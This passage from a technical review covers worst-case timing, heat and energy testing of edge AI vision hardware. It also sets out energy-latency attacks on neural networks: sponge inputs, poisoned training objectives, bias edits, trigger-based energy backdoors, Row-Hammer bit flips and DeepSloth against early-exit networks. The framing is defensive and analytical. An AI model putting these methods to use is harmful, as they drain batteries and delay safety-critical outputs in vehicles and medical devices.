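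An engineer can use static reasoning for what they can count, such as loop lengths and the largest number of detected objects, and measure the rest under heavy load. They then add a margin. The size of the margin is a judgement, and a run could still exceed it, so the device needs a fallback.

### What to time, and for how long

The timing should run from the camera to the output that the planner or alarm uses. A GPU call usually returns before the GPU has finished, so a timer that doesn't wait for the result underestimates the time. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on object trackers, avoids this error by using the GPU's own timers and waiting for the GPU to finish. But the study's total leaves out preparing the image and decoding the network's output, both of which a real device has to do.

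The first few inferences are slower because the software is still loading weights and reserving memory, so testers normally discard their timings. *TrackFlood* used 20 warm-up runs, and Sinha and colleagues used 5,000. The engineer should still record these times separately, since a device that restarts on the road will have the same slow start.

Twenty runs take less than a second, which is far too short for the chip to reach its working temperature. A simple model treats the chip as a single object that heats up towards a final temperature:

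temperature = surrounding air + R × P × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here P is the power in watts, R is the temperature rise per watt, t is the time since the start and τ is the time constant, the time the chip takes to complete 63% of its rise. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, fitted this model to an Apple laptop running an object detector and matched the measured temperature to within about 1°C. For the largest detector, τ was 20 seconds, so the chip would be within 1% of its final rise after about 92 seconds.

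Tests on small boards show that this can be far too short. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran an object detector on a Raspberry Pi 5 with its fan disconnected. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports tests of a cucumber-measuring system on the older Raspberry Pi 4. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) and *ThermE* (2026) cover models that process language, which are larger than most embedded vision networks but heat a chip in the same way.

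| Board and load | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, cucumber measurement (*CucumberVision at the Edge*) | No fan, 21°C, 30 minutes | Steady after about 90 seconds, peak 53°C, no throttling |
| Raspberry Pi 5, object detector (Marasini and Zhou) | No fan, about 23°C, 30 minutes | 84.8°C and 1,823 throttling events; 12.3 frames a second, against 14.5 with a fan |
| Raspberry Pi, vision-language model on the CPU (*Seeing at the Edge*) | Long continuous sessions | Throttling began after 14–17 minutes; output fell by about 24% |
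| Nvidia Jetson, same study | Long continuous sessions | Levelled off below about 65°C |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, language model (*ThermE*) | 48°C | First lasting cut in the GPU's clock after 22 minutes, at 98.6°C, by 6.7% |

A ten-minute test would have missed the throttling in the third and fifth rows, probably because the chip warms in seconds but the heat sink, board and case take much longer. A model with one time constant leaves out this slower warming. A test should therefore run in the real case, at the highest air temperature the device is rated for, until the temperature and clock speed have both stopped changing.

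Whether a board throttles can depend on a few degrees of air temperature and on the load. Marasini and Zhou wrote software that prevented all throttling on their fanless board by lowering the clock in advance. In exploratory tests, it stopped working once the air reached 27°C, 4 degrees above their usual laboratory temperature. Roy and colleagues cite a test of a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40°C, where an artificial stress program caused throttling but an object detector, which drew about half the power, did not.

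### Other software, crowded scenes and a weak battery

The network also shares the device with other software, which can slow it down. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano Super with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. On the board's CPU, one inference took 14.5 milliseconds on average with nothing else running and 104 milliseconds when other programs used the processor, memory, disk and radio. The outputs stayed the same, so an accuracy test would not have detected the slowdown.

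Swami's figures for lighter loads are more worrying, because the average looks safe. With the CPU at 25% load, the mean inference time was 33 milliseconds, a third of the deadline, but the slowest 1% of inferences took 111 milliseconds or more.

Swami's GPU version stayed near 10.6 milliseconds throughout. The two versions also differed in software and numerical precision, so this result doesn't establish that moving a network to the GPU protects it. The GPU network was also small enough that, at ten frames a second, it occupied the GPU for about a tenth of the time, leaving plenty of room for other work. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that the time spent launching GPU work and rescheduling CPU threads grows with the number of networks running at once.

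A safety measure can create this kind of competition. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, proposes running several different networks and combining their outputs by vote. The networks share the same chip, and if the vote needs every output, it has to wait for the slowest network. The test should therefore run the device's complete software at peak load, including logging, radio traffic and updates, plus a program that loads the memory as heavily as possible.

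Crowded scenes can add work to the stages after the network. A tracker, for example, may compare every detection with every object it already follows, so going from ten of each to 50 raises the number of comparisons from 100 to 2,500. The test set should include the busiest recordings available, with their frames played in order, because objects from earlier frames add to the tracker's work. Marasini and Zhou instead looped a 32-second video of unrelated road images about 56 times, which works well for comparing cooling methods but is a poor test of how the device handles a long traffic jam.

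A battery's voltage drops when the device draws current, and the drop equals the current multiplied by the battery's internal resistance, which rises with age and cold. In an invented example, a nearly empty cell supplies 3.6 volts at rest and the board draws 4 amperes at its peak. The voltage falls to 3.4 volts if the resistance is 0.05 ohms, but to 3.0 volts if the cell is old and its resistance is 0.15 ohms. At 3.0 volts, a board that needs 3.2 volts may slow down or restart. Marasini and Zhou logged their board's low-voltage warnings, but they powered it from a 27-watt mains supply, so an engineer would have to repeat such a test with an old battery at low charge.

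### Energy per inference

To measure energy, the tester samples the power during many inferences, adds it up over time and divides by the number of inferences. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, did this on a low-power chip, taking 1,000 samples a second. One inference lasted about 1.1 milliseconds, so each got roughly one sample. That is enough for a good average but not enough to show which input used the most energy. To find that out, the tester has to run each input many times in a row and compare the averages.

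Subtracting the power that a device draws when idle isolates the network's share, but working out battery life requires the total, because the battery supplies both. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, switching a Jetson from its 15-watt to its 7-watt mode cut the average power from 10.1 to 7.2 watts but raised the energy per cucumber from 42 to 73 joules, because the job took over twice as long. With idle power subtracted, the figures were 20 and 23 joules. An engineer who looked only at the subtracted figures would miss most of the extra energy that the slower mode uses.

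Energy use also changes with temperature. In 2023 Ahmadi and co-authors found that the surrounding temperature changed a Jetson TX2's power draw by about 20% on average and up to 40%, but its running time by at most 5%. A device can therefore meet its deadlines in the heat but drain its battery much faster than in the laboratory.

### Locked clocks and the 33-millisecond deadline

Chips normally change their clock speed from moment to moment, so two runs of the same test differ. Testers often fix the clock, as Gu and colleagues did for *TrackFlood*, so that any difference in timing comes from the input. This is right for comparing an attacked image with an ordinary one, but it also removes the slowdowns the device will have in use. The chip's thermal protection can usually override the fixed setting, but a short test in a cool room never triggers it.

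Suppose an inference takes 25 milliseconds at full speed and the deadline is 33 milliseconds, which leaves 8 milliseconds of slack. If heat makes the clock fall by 30% and the running time rises in proportion, the inference takes

25 / 0.7 = 35.7 ms

Every frame is now 2.7 milliseconds late. The test with a locked clock would have recorded no late frames. If the device queues frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second, the backlog grows by about 71 milliseconds every second. The device can tolerate a drop in clock speed of at most 1 − 25/33, or 24%.

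Real networks do not always slow down in proportion to the clock, because the time they spend waiting for memory may not change. When Marasini and Zhou lowered the clock by 25%, the frame rate fell by only about 15%. On that board, a 25-millisecond inference would have risen to about 29 milliseconds, instead of the 33 expected from a proportional slowdown. In *ThermE*, by contrast, the first clock cut of 6.7% came with response times about 7% above the mean, as the simple formula predicts. In *Seeing at the Edge*, the throttling Raspberry Pi's average clock fell by 16–20%, with dips of up to 38%, so a brief 30% drop is plausible.

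Smaller slowdowns can also combine to miss the deadline. If heat lengthens the 25-millisecond inference by 15%, it takes 28.8 milliseconds, and if other software lengthens it by 20%, it takes 30 milliseconds. Either slowdown alone still meets the deadline, but together they give 25 × 1.15 × 1.2 = 34.5 milliseconds, which misses it. At least one long run should therefore combine heat, other software, crowded scenes and a weak battery, with the clock unlocked and its speed recorded throughout. The recording itself also slows the system, and Marasini and Zhou's lowered the frame rate by 1.9%.

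### What to report

Testers usually report the mean inference time and the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of inferences finish within. At 30 frames a second, the other 1% is 18 frames a minute that take longer, so a safety report also needs the 99.9th percentile, the maximum, and the number of frames tested.

The measurement also needs to include the longest run of consecutive late frames. If 1% of the frames in an hour are late, they may be spread out singly, with the next frame making up for each one, or they may all come in a row and leave the device without an up-to-date result for 36 seconds.

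A simulation by Roy and colleagues shows how much an average can leave out. They modelled a robot in air at 45°C. When it always used its largest detector, it missed 60% of its deadlines and went up to 12.5 seconds without an on-time result. When it switched to a smaller detector after a late frame, it still missed 44%, but the longest gap was 0.9 seconds. At 55°C, the robot with the large detector had a gap of 91 seconds in a two-minute mission. These conditions are harsh, and the researchers chose the heating figures themselves. They also set the deadline so tightly that the large detector missed it half the time even when cool.

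The engineer can compare the longest gap with the time budget. The car that recognised an obstacle at 80 metres had about 220 milliseconds for its network and post-processing. If these normally take 25 milliseconds, 195 are left. Each lost frame takes up another 33 milliseconds, so the car can lose at most five frames in a row and still stop in time.

### Two recalls without an attacker

Two recalls of Tesla cars show that computers in vehicles can overheat or wear out their memory in ordinary use. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the processor behind the centre screen could overheat while the car was fast charging or preparing to. The processor then slowed down or restarted, which could make the screen lag or go blank. Drivers could lose the rear-view camera image, the windscreen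 controls, the warning lights and the display of the selected gear. The recall covered 129,960 cars, and Tesla fixed the fault with a software update that manages the processor's temperature better.

Tesla estimated that 1% of those cars had the defect. If so, a test of one car would almost certainly have missed it, and a tester would need about 300 cars to have a 95% chance of including a defective one. A heat test should therefore cover several units. It should also include charging, which heats the car even when it is parked.

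The 2021 recall concerned flash memory, which wears out after a limited number of erase and write cycles. NHTSA had investigated touchscreen failures and tentatively concluded that the memory wore out too early. Tesla disputed this on 27 January 2021 but filed a recall two days later for Model S cars from 2012–2018 and Model X cars from 2016–2018. Justia's copy of the regulator's record, *TESLA MODEL X 2018* (2021), gives the number of cars as 134,951. Tesla told its workshops that cars with older software could lose the rear-view camera display, the exterior turn signals, and the controls for clearing the windscreen. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-035* says owners would get a warning one to six months before the memory wore out.

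Both recalls concerned displays and controls. The trade publication Blocks and Files reports that the older cars' screen, which could go blank, was also involved in the Autopilot system and driver alerts, but neither recall was for a driving network that ran late.

A half-hour test would not have revealed the worn-out memory, but the engineer could have predicted the wear from the rate of writing. Blocks and Files reports that the memory is rated for 3,000 cycles. At 8 gigabytes per cycle, that allows at most 24 terabytes of writing, or about 13 gigabytes a day for five years. A device that saves camera frames or logs every inference can exceed that rate, so the long test should also record how much data the device writes.

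## Inputs and altered models that raise the energy of each inference

After finding the ordinary worst case, an engineer needs to work out how much more energy an attacker could make each inference use. On a chip that saves energy by skipping zeros, an attacker can try to remove the saving by choosing the input or by altering the network before the manufacturer installs it. The network still has the same layers and processes images of the same size, so the engineer can calculate an upper limit on the increase without relying on research into specific attacks.

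### How skipping zeros saves energy

The zeros that a chip can skip come largely from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the step that replaces negative activations with zero. If the next layer receives the values 0, 0.7, 0 and 1.2, two of its four multiplications give zero, whatever the weights are. Some chips switch the multiplier off for those two steps, which saves energy but no time. Others skip to the next non-zero value, which saves both energy and time.

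A chip can also compress the zeros when it moves activations to and from external memory, which can save more energy than skipping multiplications by zero. For their accelerator simulator, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that fetching one 32-bit number from external memory uses 1,950 picojoules and multiplying two numbers uses 3.7 picojoules, so one fetch uses as much energy as about 500 multiplications.

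*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites results from Cnvlutin, an early accelerator that skips operations involving a zero. In the networks its designers studied, 44% of operations involved a zero. Skipping them roughly halved the chip's energy use and let it process 37% more images in the same time.

Zero weights can also save energy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite figures for Samsung's Exynos 9820 phone chip, which performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt when no weights are zero and 11.5 trillion when 75% are. These zeros are the same for every input, so only someone who alters the model can remove them.

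### The most an attacker can gain

Let d be the share of values that are normally non-zero, and s the share of the device's energy that normally goes on multiplying them. If every value becomes non-zero, the multiplications use 1/d times as much energy and the rest of the device uses the same as before:

energy under attack / normal energy = (1 − s) + s/d

Suppose that a device skips multiplications by zero, that 60% of values are normally non-zero, and that multiplications use 40% of the device's energy. An input that leaves no zeros then raises energy use to 0.6 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 1.27 times the normal level, an increase of at most about 27%.

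This ceiling assumes that the rest of the device uses the same energy however long the inference takes. That is reasonable for a device that is always on, but one that sleeps between inferences would stay awake longer and use more energy. In the extreme case, where the whole device's energy use is proportional to the running time, it is multiplied by 1/0.6, an increase of 67%.

The same input has very different effects on the devices whose budgets were worked out earlier. The navigation network on the 27-gram drone used less than 1.6% of the drone's power, so even if all of that went to multiplications, a fully dense input would raise total power by about 1%. In the hypothetical implant, a 10-microwatt network shortened the battery's life from 10 years to 7.6. If an attacker could keep that network fully dense permanently, it would use 16.7 microwatts and the battery would last 6.6 years.

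An engineer can measure the worst case for attacks on activation sparsity without staging one. If the chip allows it, they can turn zero-skipping off and run the network on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, they can run a test copy of the network modified to produce no zeros. If the device stays within its energy and heat budgets in that test, no such attack can make it exceed them.

### Searching for expensive inputs

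One of the two methods Shumailov and colleagues used to find sponge examples was a genetic algorithm, which needs no knowledge of the network, only a way to measure the energy or time of each run. It starts with a pool of random images or sentences and measures a run on each one. It keeps the 10% that used the most energy or time, combines and randomly changes them to make a new pool, and repeats the process. An attacker who has the network's weights can replace the measurement with an estimate based on the number of operations.

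The other method, an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, always needs the model's weights. It calculates how each pixel affects the activations and adjusts the image to increase them in all layers at once. The researchers used it only on images, because text cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can.

"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" tested language models on a server processor, a desktop graphics card and a simulated accelerator. The simulator counts operations and memory accesses but cannot predict running time. Sponge examples, which are inputs designed to raise energy use, often increased the energy of translation models about 30-fold. On the graphics card, one model used 41 times as much energy as it did for ordinary text of the same length, but on one short language-understanding task the increase was only 11%. The large increases came mainly from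 sentences that split into many more pieces than usual and produced much longer outputs, and had little to do with the number of zeros in the model's calculations.

For images, the researchers used the simulator. Across seven image classifiers, sponge examples used 1–3% more energy than ordinary photographs. L-BFGS usually raised energy use more than the genetic algorithm did. The genetic algorithm raised ResNet-18's energy use by only 0.1%, and its best images for MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, used slightly less energy than photographs.

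Random strings took more energy to process than normal sentences because they split into more pieces, but random images took less than photographs because they produced fewer non-zero values. Jamming a camera with visual noise may therefore slightly reduce the chip's energy use.

### Why the effect on images is so small

In ResNet-18, L-BFGS raised the share of non-zero values after the ReLU steps from 60% to 69%. The share over the whole network rose only from 87% to 90%, because values elsewhere are rarely exactly zero, whatever the image. Zero-skipping saved only 13% of this network's energy before the attack, so even an attack that eliminated every zero could raise its energy use by only about 15%.

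The search may also have increased the wrong quantity, the size of the activations. A chip uses the same energy to multiply by 5 as to multiply by 1, so the attack raises energy use only when it turns a zero into a non-zero value. Cinà and colleagues tested this by training networks to have larger activations, by the same measure of size. In simulation, these networks used between 25% less and 1% more energy than normal ones.

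*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) mentions that Phantom Sponges, an attack on object detectors, began as an attempt to find one fixed image pattern that would make the detector's own layers use more energy. That attempt reportedly failed, so the attack targeted the removal of duplicate bounding boxes instead.

Reproducing the measurements on real hardware is also difficult. Shumailov and colleagues warn that energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10 when they ran some of their attacks on two similar servers. For images, they found the differences on graphics cards too small to observe reliably, though still statistically detectable. An engineer who repeats the attack on an image classifier and sees an increase of about 3% has reproduced the original result. The 30-fold increases occurred in language models, and an assessor should not apply them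 to a network that processes camera frames.

### Planting the effect during training

Sponge poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues introduced, makes the network use more energy on every input, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the camera or the scene. The attacker needs some control over training, which they could get if, for example, a company pays an outside firm to train its network or uses federated learning, in which many devices each compute part of the training and send in their updates.

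Normal training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The poisoned version subtracts a second term, so that training also rewards non-zero activations:

training objective = error − λ × (approximate number of non-zero activations)

The attacker chooses λ, which sets the weight of the second term. Training follows gradual slopes, and a count of non-zero values has none, so Cinà and colleagues approximate the count. Each activation φ contributes φ²/(φ² + σ), where σ is a very small number. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes nothing, one of 0.1 contributes 0.99 and one of 5 contributes almost exactly 1.

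Making a value 0.1 therefore improves the training objective almost as much as making it 5, so the trained network produces many small non-zero values. These barely affect its answers, but the chip can no longer skip them. Most of the change occurs in the ReLU and max-pooling steps, because the convolution steps hardly ever produce zeros anyway. In some layers, every ReLU output became non-zero.

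Whether the attacker controlled 5% or 15% of the training updates hardly mattered, but the choice of λ mattered much more. Cinà and colleagues used the same simulator as Shumailov and colleagues, so both attacks can be compared with their ceilings. Each ceiling below is the energy an unaltered network uses on ordinary images without zero-skipping, divided by the energy it uses with zero-skipping.

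| Attack | Network and images | Ceiling | Simulated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image (L-BFGS) | ResNet-18, photographs | 15% | 3% |
| Chosen image (L-BFGS) | MobileNet-V2, photographs | 22% | 3% |
| Chosen image (L-BFGS) | DenseNet-161, photographs | 41% | 2% |
| Poisoned training | ResNet-18, traffic signs | 30% | 26% |
| Poisoned training | VGG16, traffic signs | 41% | 35% |
| Poisoned training | VGG16, faces | 59% | 57% |

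Poisoning removed most of the saving in these three cases, while the chosen images removed at most about a fifth of it. The largest increase, a factor of 1.57, is close to the limit for that network, so a better attack of this kind could add little. These figures cover only the accelerator and its memory, so the increase for a whole device would be smaller.

Checking accuracy would not reliably reveal the attack. The poisoned VGG16 recognised 93.2% of traffic signs, compared with 93.3% for the clean version, and its accuracy on faces rose from 77.1% to 79.7%. The poisoned ResNet-18 lost about two percentage points on traffic signs. A customer might notice that drop only if they had a clean network for comparison.

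Cinà and colleagues argue that checking the energy would not help much either. Normal networks differ widely in how much energy they save by skipping zeros, so a customer can't easily tell how much a clean version should use. They also argue that an attacker can choose λ to stay below any maximum the customer sets. Even then, a manufacturer that derives the maximum from the battery and measures the finished network on the real chip may receive a wasteful network, but not one that exceeds that maximum on the inputs it tested.

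### Tests on phones

Wang and colleagues tried sponge poisoning on real phones. They trained MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, with 25% of its training data poisoned, and ran it repeatedly on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, in flight mode with the screen dimmed. The normal network used 16% of the battery, and the poisoned versions used 17%, 20% and 21% with λ set to 1, 10 and 20.

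The displayed figures, 16% and 21%, differ by almost a third. Because the phone shows only whole percentages, rounding alone means the true increase could be anywhere from 24% to 39%.

The effect is much smaller when calculated from the phone's own power readings. After the first ten rounds, which the researchers recorded separately because the phone was still heating up, the phone averaged 6.3 watts with the normal network and 7.1 watts with the most strongly poisoned one. But the poisoned network finished sooner, in 2,033 seconds instead of 2,229. Multiplying power by time gives 14.1 kilojoules for the normal network and 14.4 for the poisoned one, about 2% more.

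The two methods again gave conflicting results for the older MobileNetV2. Battery use rose from 16% to 20%, while the average power reading fell slightly and the running time barely changed. On an older phone processor, the Snapdragon 845, the results were inconclusive for both networks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable. This could be because the newer chip skips zero activations and the older one does not, but the tests do not establish that either chip skips them. Gu and colleagues note that the benefit of skipping zeros depends on support in both the hardware and the software. Running each network several times in random order, with a power meter between the battery and the phone, would show much more clearly whether the newer chip is more vulnerable.

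### Changing the weights directly

An attacker can raise a network's energy use without taking part in its training. *The SkipSponge attack*, by te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025), describes an attack that directly changes the parameters of a trained network and needs only a few data samples. Anyone who can alter the model file, for example on a public download site or in a software update, could therefore carry it out.

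Small changes to a model can be enough to reduce the number of zeros. Each neuron adds a fixed number, its bias, to its weighted sum before the ReLU step. Suppose that, with the bias included, a neuron's sums for four positions in an image are −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The ReLU turns the two negative sums into zeros. If an attacker raises the bias by 0.2, the sums become −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and only one zero remains. The attacker has to choose neurons where this shift hardly affects the model's answer, and a few samples can be enough to check that.

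An energy backdoor raises a network's energy use only when a trigger appears in the input, such as a particular sticker in the camera's view. The network therefore passes both an accuracy test and an energy test on ordinary images. Battery drain adds up over many inferences, so a rare trigger does little harm. If a trigger appears in 1% of frames and raises the energy of those inferences by 57%, the average rises by only about 0.6%. An attacker who wants to empty the battery has to keep the trigger in view, perhaps by sticking it to the lens. Neither a backdoor nor a changed bias can make the network use more energy than a fully dense one, so the test with zero-skipping turned off covers both. If the original network also has many zero weights that the chip skips, the test has to remove those savings too.

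### Spiking networks

Zeros affect energy use most in spiking neural networks, which some designers use for sensors that must run constantly on little power. A spiking neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a short pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. A chip designed for such networks does almost no work for a neuron that does not spike. When a neuron spikes, the chip performs one small calculation, called a synaptic operation, for each neuron that receives the spike.

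Spiking neural networks produce very few spikes on ordinary inputs, so their energy use can rise by a much larger factor. For these networks, d in the formula above is the number of spikes divided by the number there would be if every neuron spiked at every time step. If d is 5% on ordinary inputs (an invented figure), the energy for synaptic operations could in principle rise by a factor of 20.

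Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three spiking networks. The first recognised handwritten digits and the second recognised hand gestures, both from cameras that report changes in brightness instead of whole frames, and the third recognised spoken digits. When they calculated a separate change for each input, synaptic operations rose by factors of 1.5, 2.6 and 1.6 respectively, and the network gave the same answer as before at least 98% of the time. These increases are broadly in line with SpikeAttack, an earlier attack on still images converted into spikes, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos say increased the number of spikes by a factor of 1.7–2.5.

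Calculating these changes is too slow for a live attack on the gesture network. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, finding the best change took an average of four minutes per gesture, but each gesture lasts under 1.5 seconds. The researchers therefore also made one fixed pattern for each network, which took about a minute, and applied it to every input.

| Network | Separate change for each input | One fixed pattern | Answers unchanged with the fixed pattern |
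|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50× | 1.19× | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61× | 1.24× | 73% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60× | 1.09× | 89% |

The fixed pattern is easier to use, but it lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, which makes it easier to notice. Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could introduce the pattern with a steady light in front of the camera, a constant sound near the microphone or a tampered sensor driver. They tested it by changing recorded data, so it is still unclear whether a steady light could reproduce the pattern precisely enough.

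They also estimated the energy rather than measuring it on a chip. They multiplied the number of synaptic operations by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip, and left out the power the chip uses when no neuron spikes and the energy for updating the neurons. A real chip uses this energy with or without an attack, so the percentage increase would probably be smaller than in the table.

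By this estimate, one run of the gesture network takes 9.0 millijoules normally, 9.8 with the fixed pattern and 22.2 with a separate change for each input. At one run per second, the network uses 776 joules a day without any attack, and the fixed pattern adds 70 joules. The added energy alone would be too much for a pacemaker-sized battery of 10 kilojoules, but the network's normal use would already empty that battery in 13 days.

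Such a network would more plausibly run on the wearable from the earlier example, which stores 1 kilojoule and can use an average of 12 milliwatts. The network normally uses 9.0 milliwatts and uses 9.8 with the fixed pattern, which is still within the budget if the other parts need little. The stronger attack would raise this to 22.2 milliwatts and empty the battery in twelve and a half hours, but it would need a data-centre processor working for four minutes on every second of sensor data.

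Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an attack called EOS that alters the chip's memory, flipping a few bits in the stored thresholds so that neurons spike more readily. It exploits Row-Hammer, a hardware weakness in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs the rows beside it.

### Wearable sensors and medical devices

In the study closest to a health device, *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) applied sponge poisoning to two small networks that recognise activities such as walking from smartphone motion sensors. They also tested pruning, which removes the weights or neurons that contribute least, as a possible remedy. Designers often prune networks for small devices anyway, and pruning can be done after training, when the buyer already has the network.

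Hasan and colleagues report that energy and latency rose as they poisoned more of the training data, and that pruning reduced both. Removing 10% of the neurons was enough to lower them markedly while keeping accuracy similar. Pruning individual weights preserved accuracy better than removing whole neurons.

However, their measurements are too weak to support firm conclusions about wearables. The networks ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and a software package estimated their energy use. Some readings were at or near zero because the networks used so little energy. The starting value for the unpoisoned network also varied between runs. Graphics cards generally do not skip zero activations, so it is unclear why poisoning would raise the energy use on this machine.

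Pruning also lowered the energy of the unpoisoned networks, as expected when part of a network is removed, so a drop in the poisoned network's energy does not show that pruning removed the attack. To show that, the researchers would have to find a smaller gap between the poisoned and normal networks after pruning both by the same amount, but the readings are too close to zero to measure that change reliably.

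None of the experiments described here used a medical device. Shumailov, Cinà and their colleagues used a simulator for their image results, and Wang and colleagues used phones. Raptis and Stratigopoulos list heart and brain monitoring as uses for spiking networks, but they tested the networks on digits and gestures. Wider research on attacks against neural networks on small devices has mostly focused on other problems. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers and compared defences by how well they protect the model's confidentiality and integrity, but did not include availability as a separate measure.

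For an implant or a heart monitor, the manufacturer therefore has to produce its own figures. The first step is to find out whether the chip skips zeros. If it does, the test with zero-skipping turned off gives the largest possible increase in energy per inference. Multiplying that increase by the number of inferences a day gives the extra daily energy use, which shows how many months of battery life could be lost.

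## Networks that decide how much to compute

Skipping zeros saves energy inside each layer, but a network can save more by skipping whole stages of computation. It can stop early on an easy image, skip layers, ignore uninformative parts of the image, or process easy inputs on the device and send only the hard ones to a server. An attacker can cancel these savings too by altering easy inputs so that the network treats them as hard.

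In most of these designs, an attack can multiply the arithmetic by at most 1/c, where c is the average share of the full arithmetic that the network does on ordinary inputs. The limit is much higher for models that write text and for chains of several models, because the attacker can also make a stage run more times.

### How early exit works and how an attack prevents it

A network with early exits has small extra classifiers at some of its intermediate layers. It handles an image as follows:

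1. It runs the layers up to the first exit.
2. The classifier there assigns a probability to every class.
3. If the highest probability exceeds the exit's threshold, the network returns that class and stops.
4. Otherwise it continues to the next exit and repeats the test. If it passes every exit, the last layer gives the answer.

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network stops at the first exit if that exit gives an image a 95% probability of being a dog, but continues to later layers if it gives 60% for dog and 30% for cat. Some designs instead test the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. Lower confidence thresholds save more computation but cause more errors.

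An attacker wants confidence to be low at every exit. With ten classes, confidence is lowest and entropy is highest when each class has a probability of 10%, so one target defeats both tests. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, built an attack called DeepSloth that aims for this even spread. It calculates how each pixel affects the probabilities at the exits, changes the pixels slightly to make those probabilities more even, and repeats. No pixel may change by more than 3% of the brightness range, so the image looks almost the same. The calculation has to cover all the early exits, because high confidence at any one of them ends the run.

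Attacks designed to cause wrong answers usually don't slow the network down and can even speed it up. One such attack cut a VGG-16 network's accuracy from 89% to 10%, and the network stopped earlier than before because it assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

Hong and colleagues measure the saving with an efficacy score, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of images finished against the fraction of the full computation used. The score is close to 1 if nearly all images leave at the first exits and 0 if none leaves early. They tested four networks on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200. The table gives their main results for three of the networks.

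| Network and images | Efficacy, normal → attacked | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88% → 13% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 → 0.00 | 57% → 2% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87% → 12% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 → 0.02 | 57% → 6% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 → 0.06 | 55% → 7% |

The attack removed nearly all the saving in every case. It also lowered accuracy, which would reveal it to anyone who checks the answers, but an attacker can avoid most of that loss by aiming for probabilities that slightly favour the correct class. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this version left accuracy at 81% and efficacy at 0.02.

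In these results, the attacker knows the network's weights and can alter each image on its way from the camera. Attackers with less access did much worse. A single fixed pattern added to every CIFAR-10 image lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62 and MSDNet's from 0.89 to 0.85. Images altered to slow MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, but images altered to slow VGG-16 hardly affected MSDNet. Random noise reduced efficacy by about 3% at most.

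Hong and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images to make them more resistant. The best of these kept an efficacy of 0.44 under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 72% instead of 89%.

### Splitting the network between a device and a server

Early exit also lets a designer put the first layers on a small device and the rest on a server. The device sends an input on only if its own exit is unsure. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet at its first exit and estimated that a round trip to a nearby Amazon server takes 11 milliseconds. If the time on the device is negligible, then:

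average latency = share of inputs sent × round-trip time

On CIFAR-10, the device sent 5% of ordinary images, so the average time was about 0.5 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, it sent 67%, so the average was 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96% of images on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on Tiny ImageNet, and the average rose to about 11 milliseconds on both.

The attack raised latency by a factor of 22 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, although it worked about equally well on both. Without the attack, the device could answer nearly all the CIFAR-10 images itself, but it already sent two-thirds of the harder Tiny ImageNet images to the server, so latency had less room to rise. The factor of 22 exceeds 20, the maximum possible when 5% of images normally go to the server, because the researchers rounded the original latency of 0.55 milliseconds down to 0.5.

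Neither factor is enough to tell whether the device would fail. A car at 30 m/s travels 33 centimetres in 11 milliseconds, and the few hard CIFAR-10 images took that long even without an attack. If the designer has set the deadline to allow for those images, the attack makes slow answers common, but they still arrive on time unless the link or the server becomes congested. A mobile connection with a 100-millisecond round trip would leave much less time to spare. For a battery-powered device, the larger problem may be the energy used by the radio, which has to transmit 19 times as many CIFAR-10 images.

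The paper's headline figure is an amplification of 1.5–5. Gu and colleagues explain in their survey that this figure compares the added latency with the time the attacker spends on each image, about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. An attack this fast can alter live video, whereas the strongest attack on spiking networks needed four minutes per gesture.

### Skipping layers and image patches

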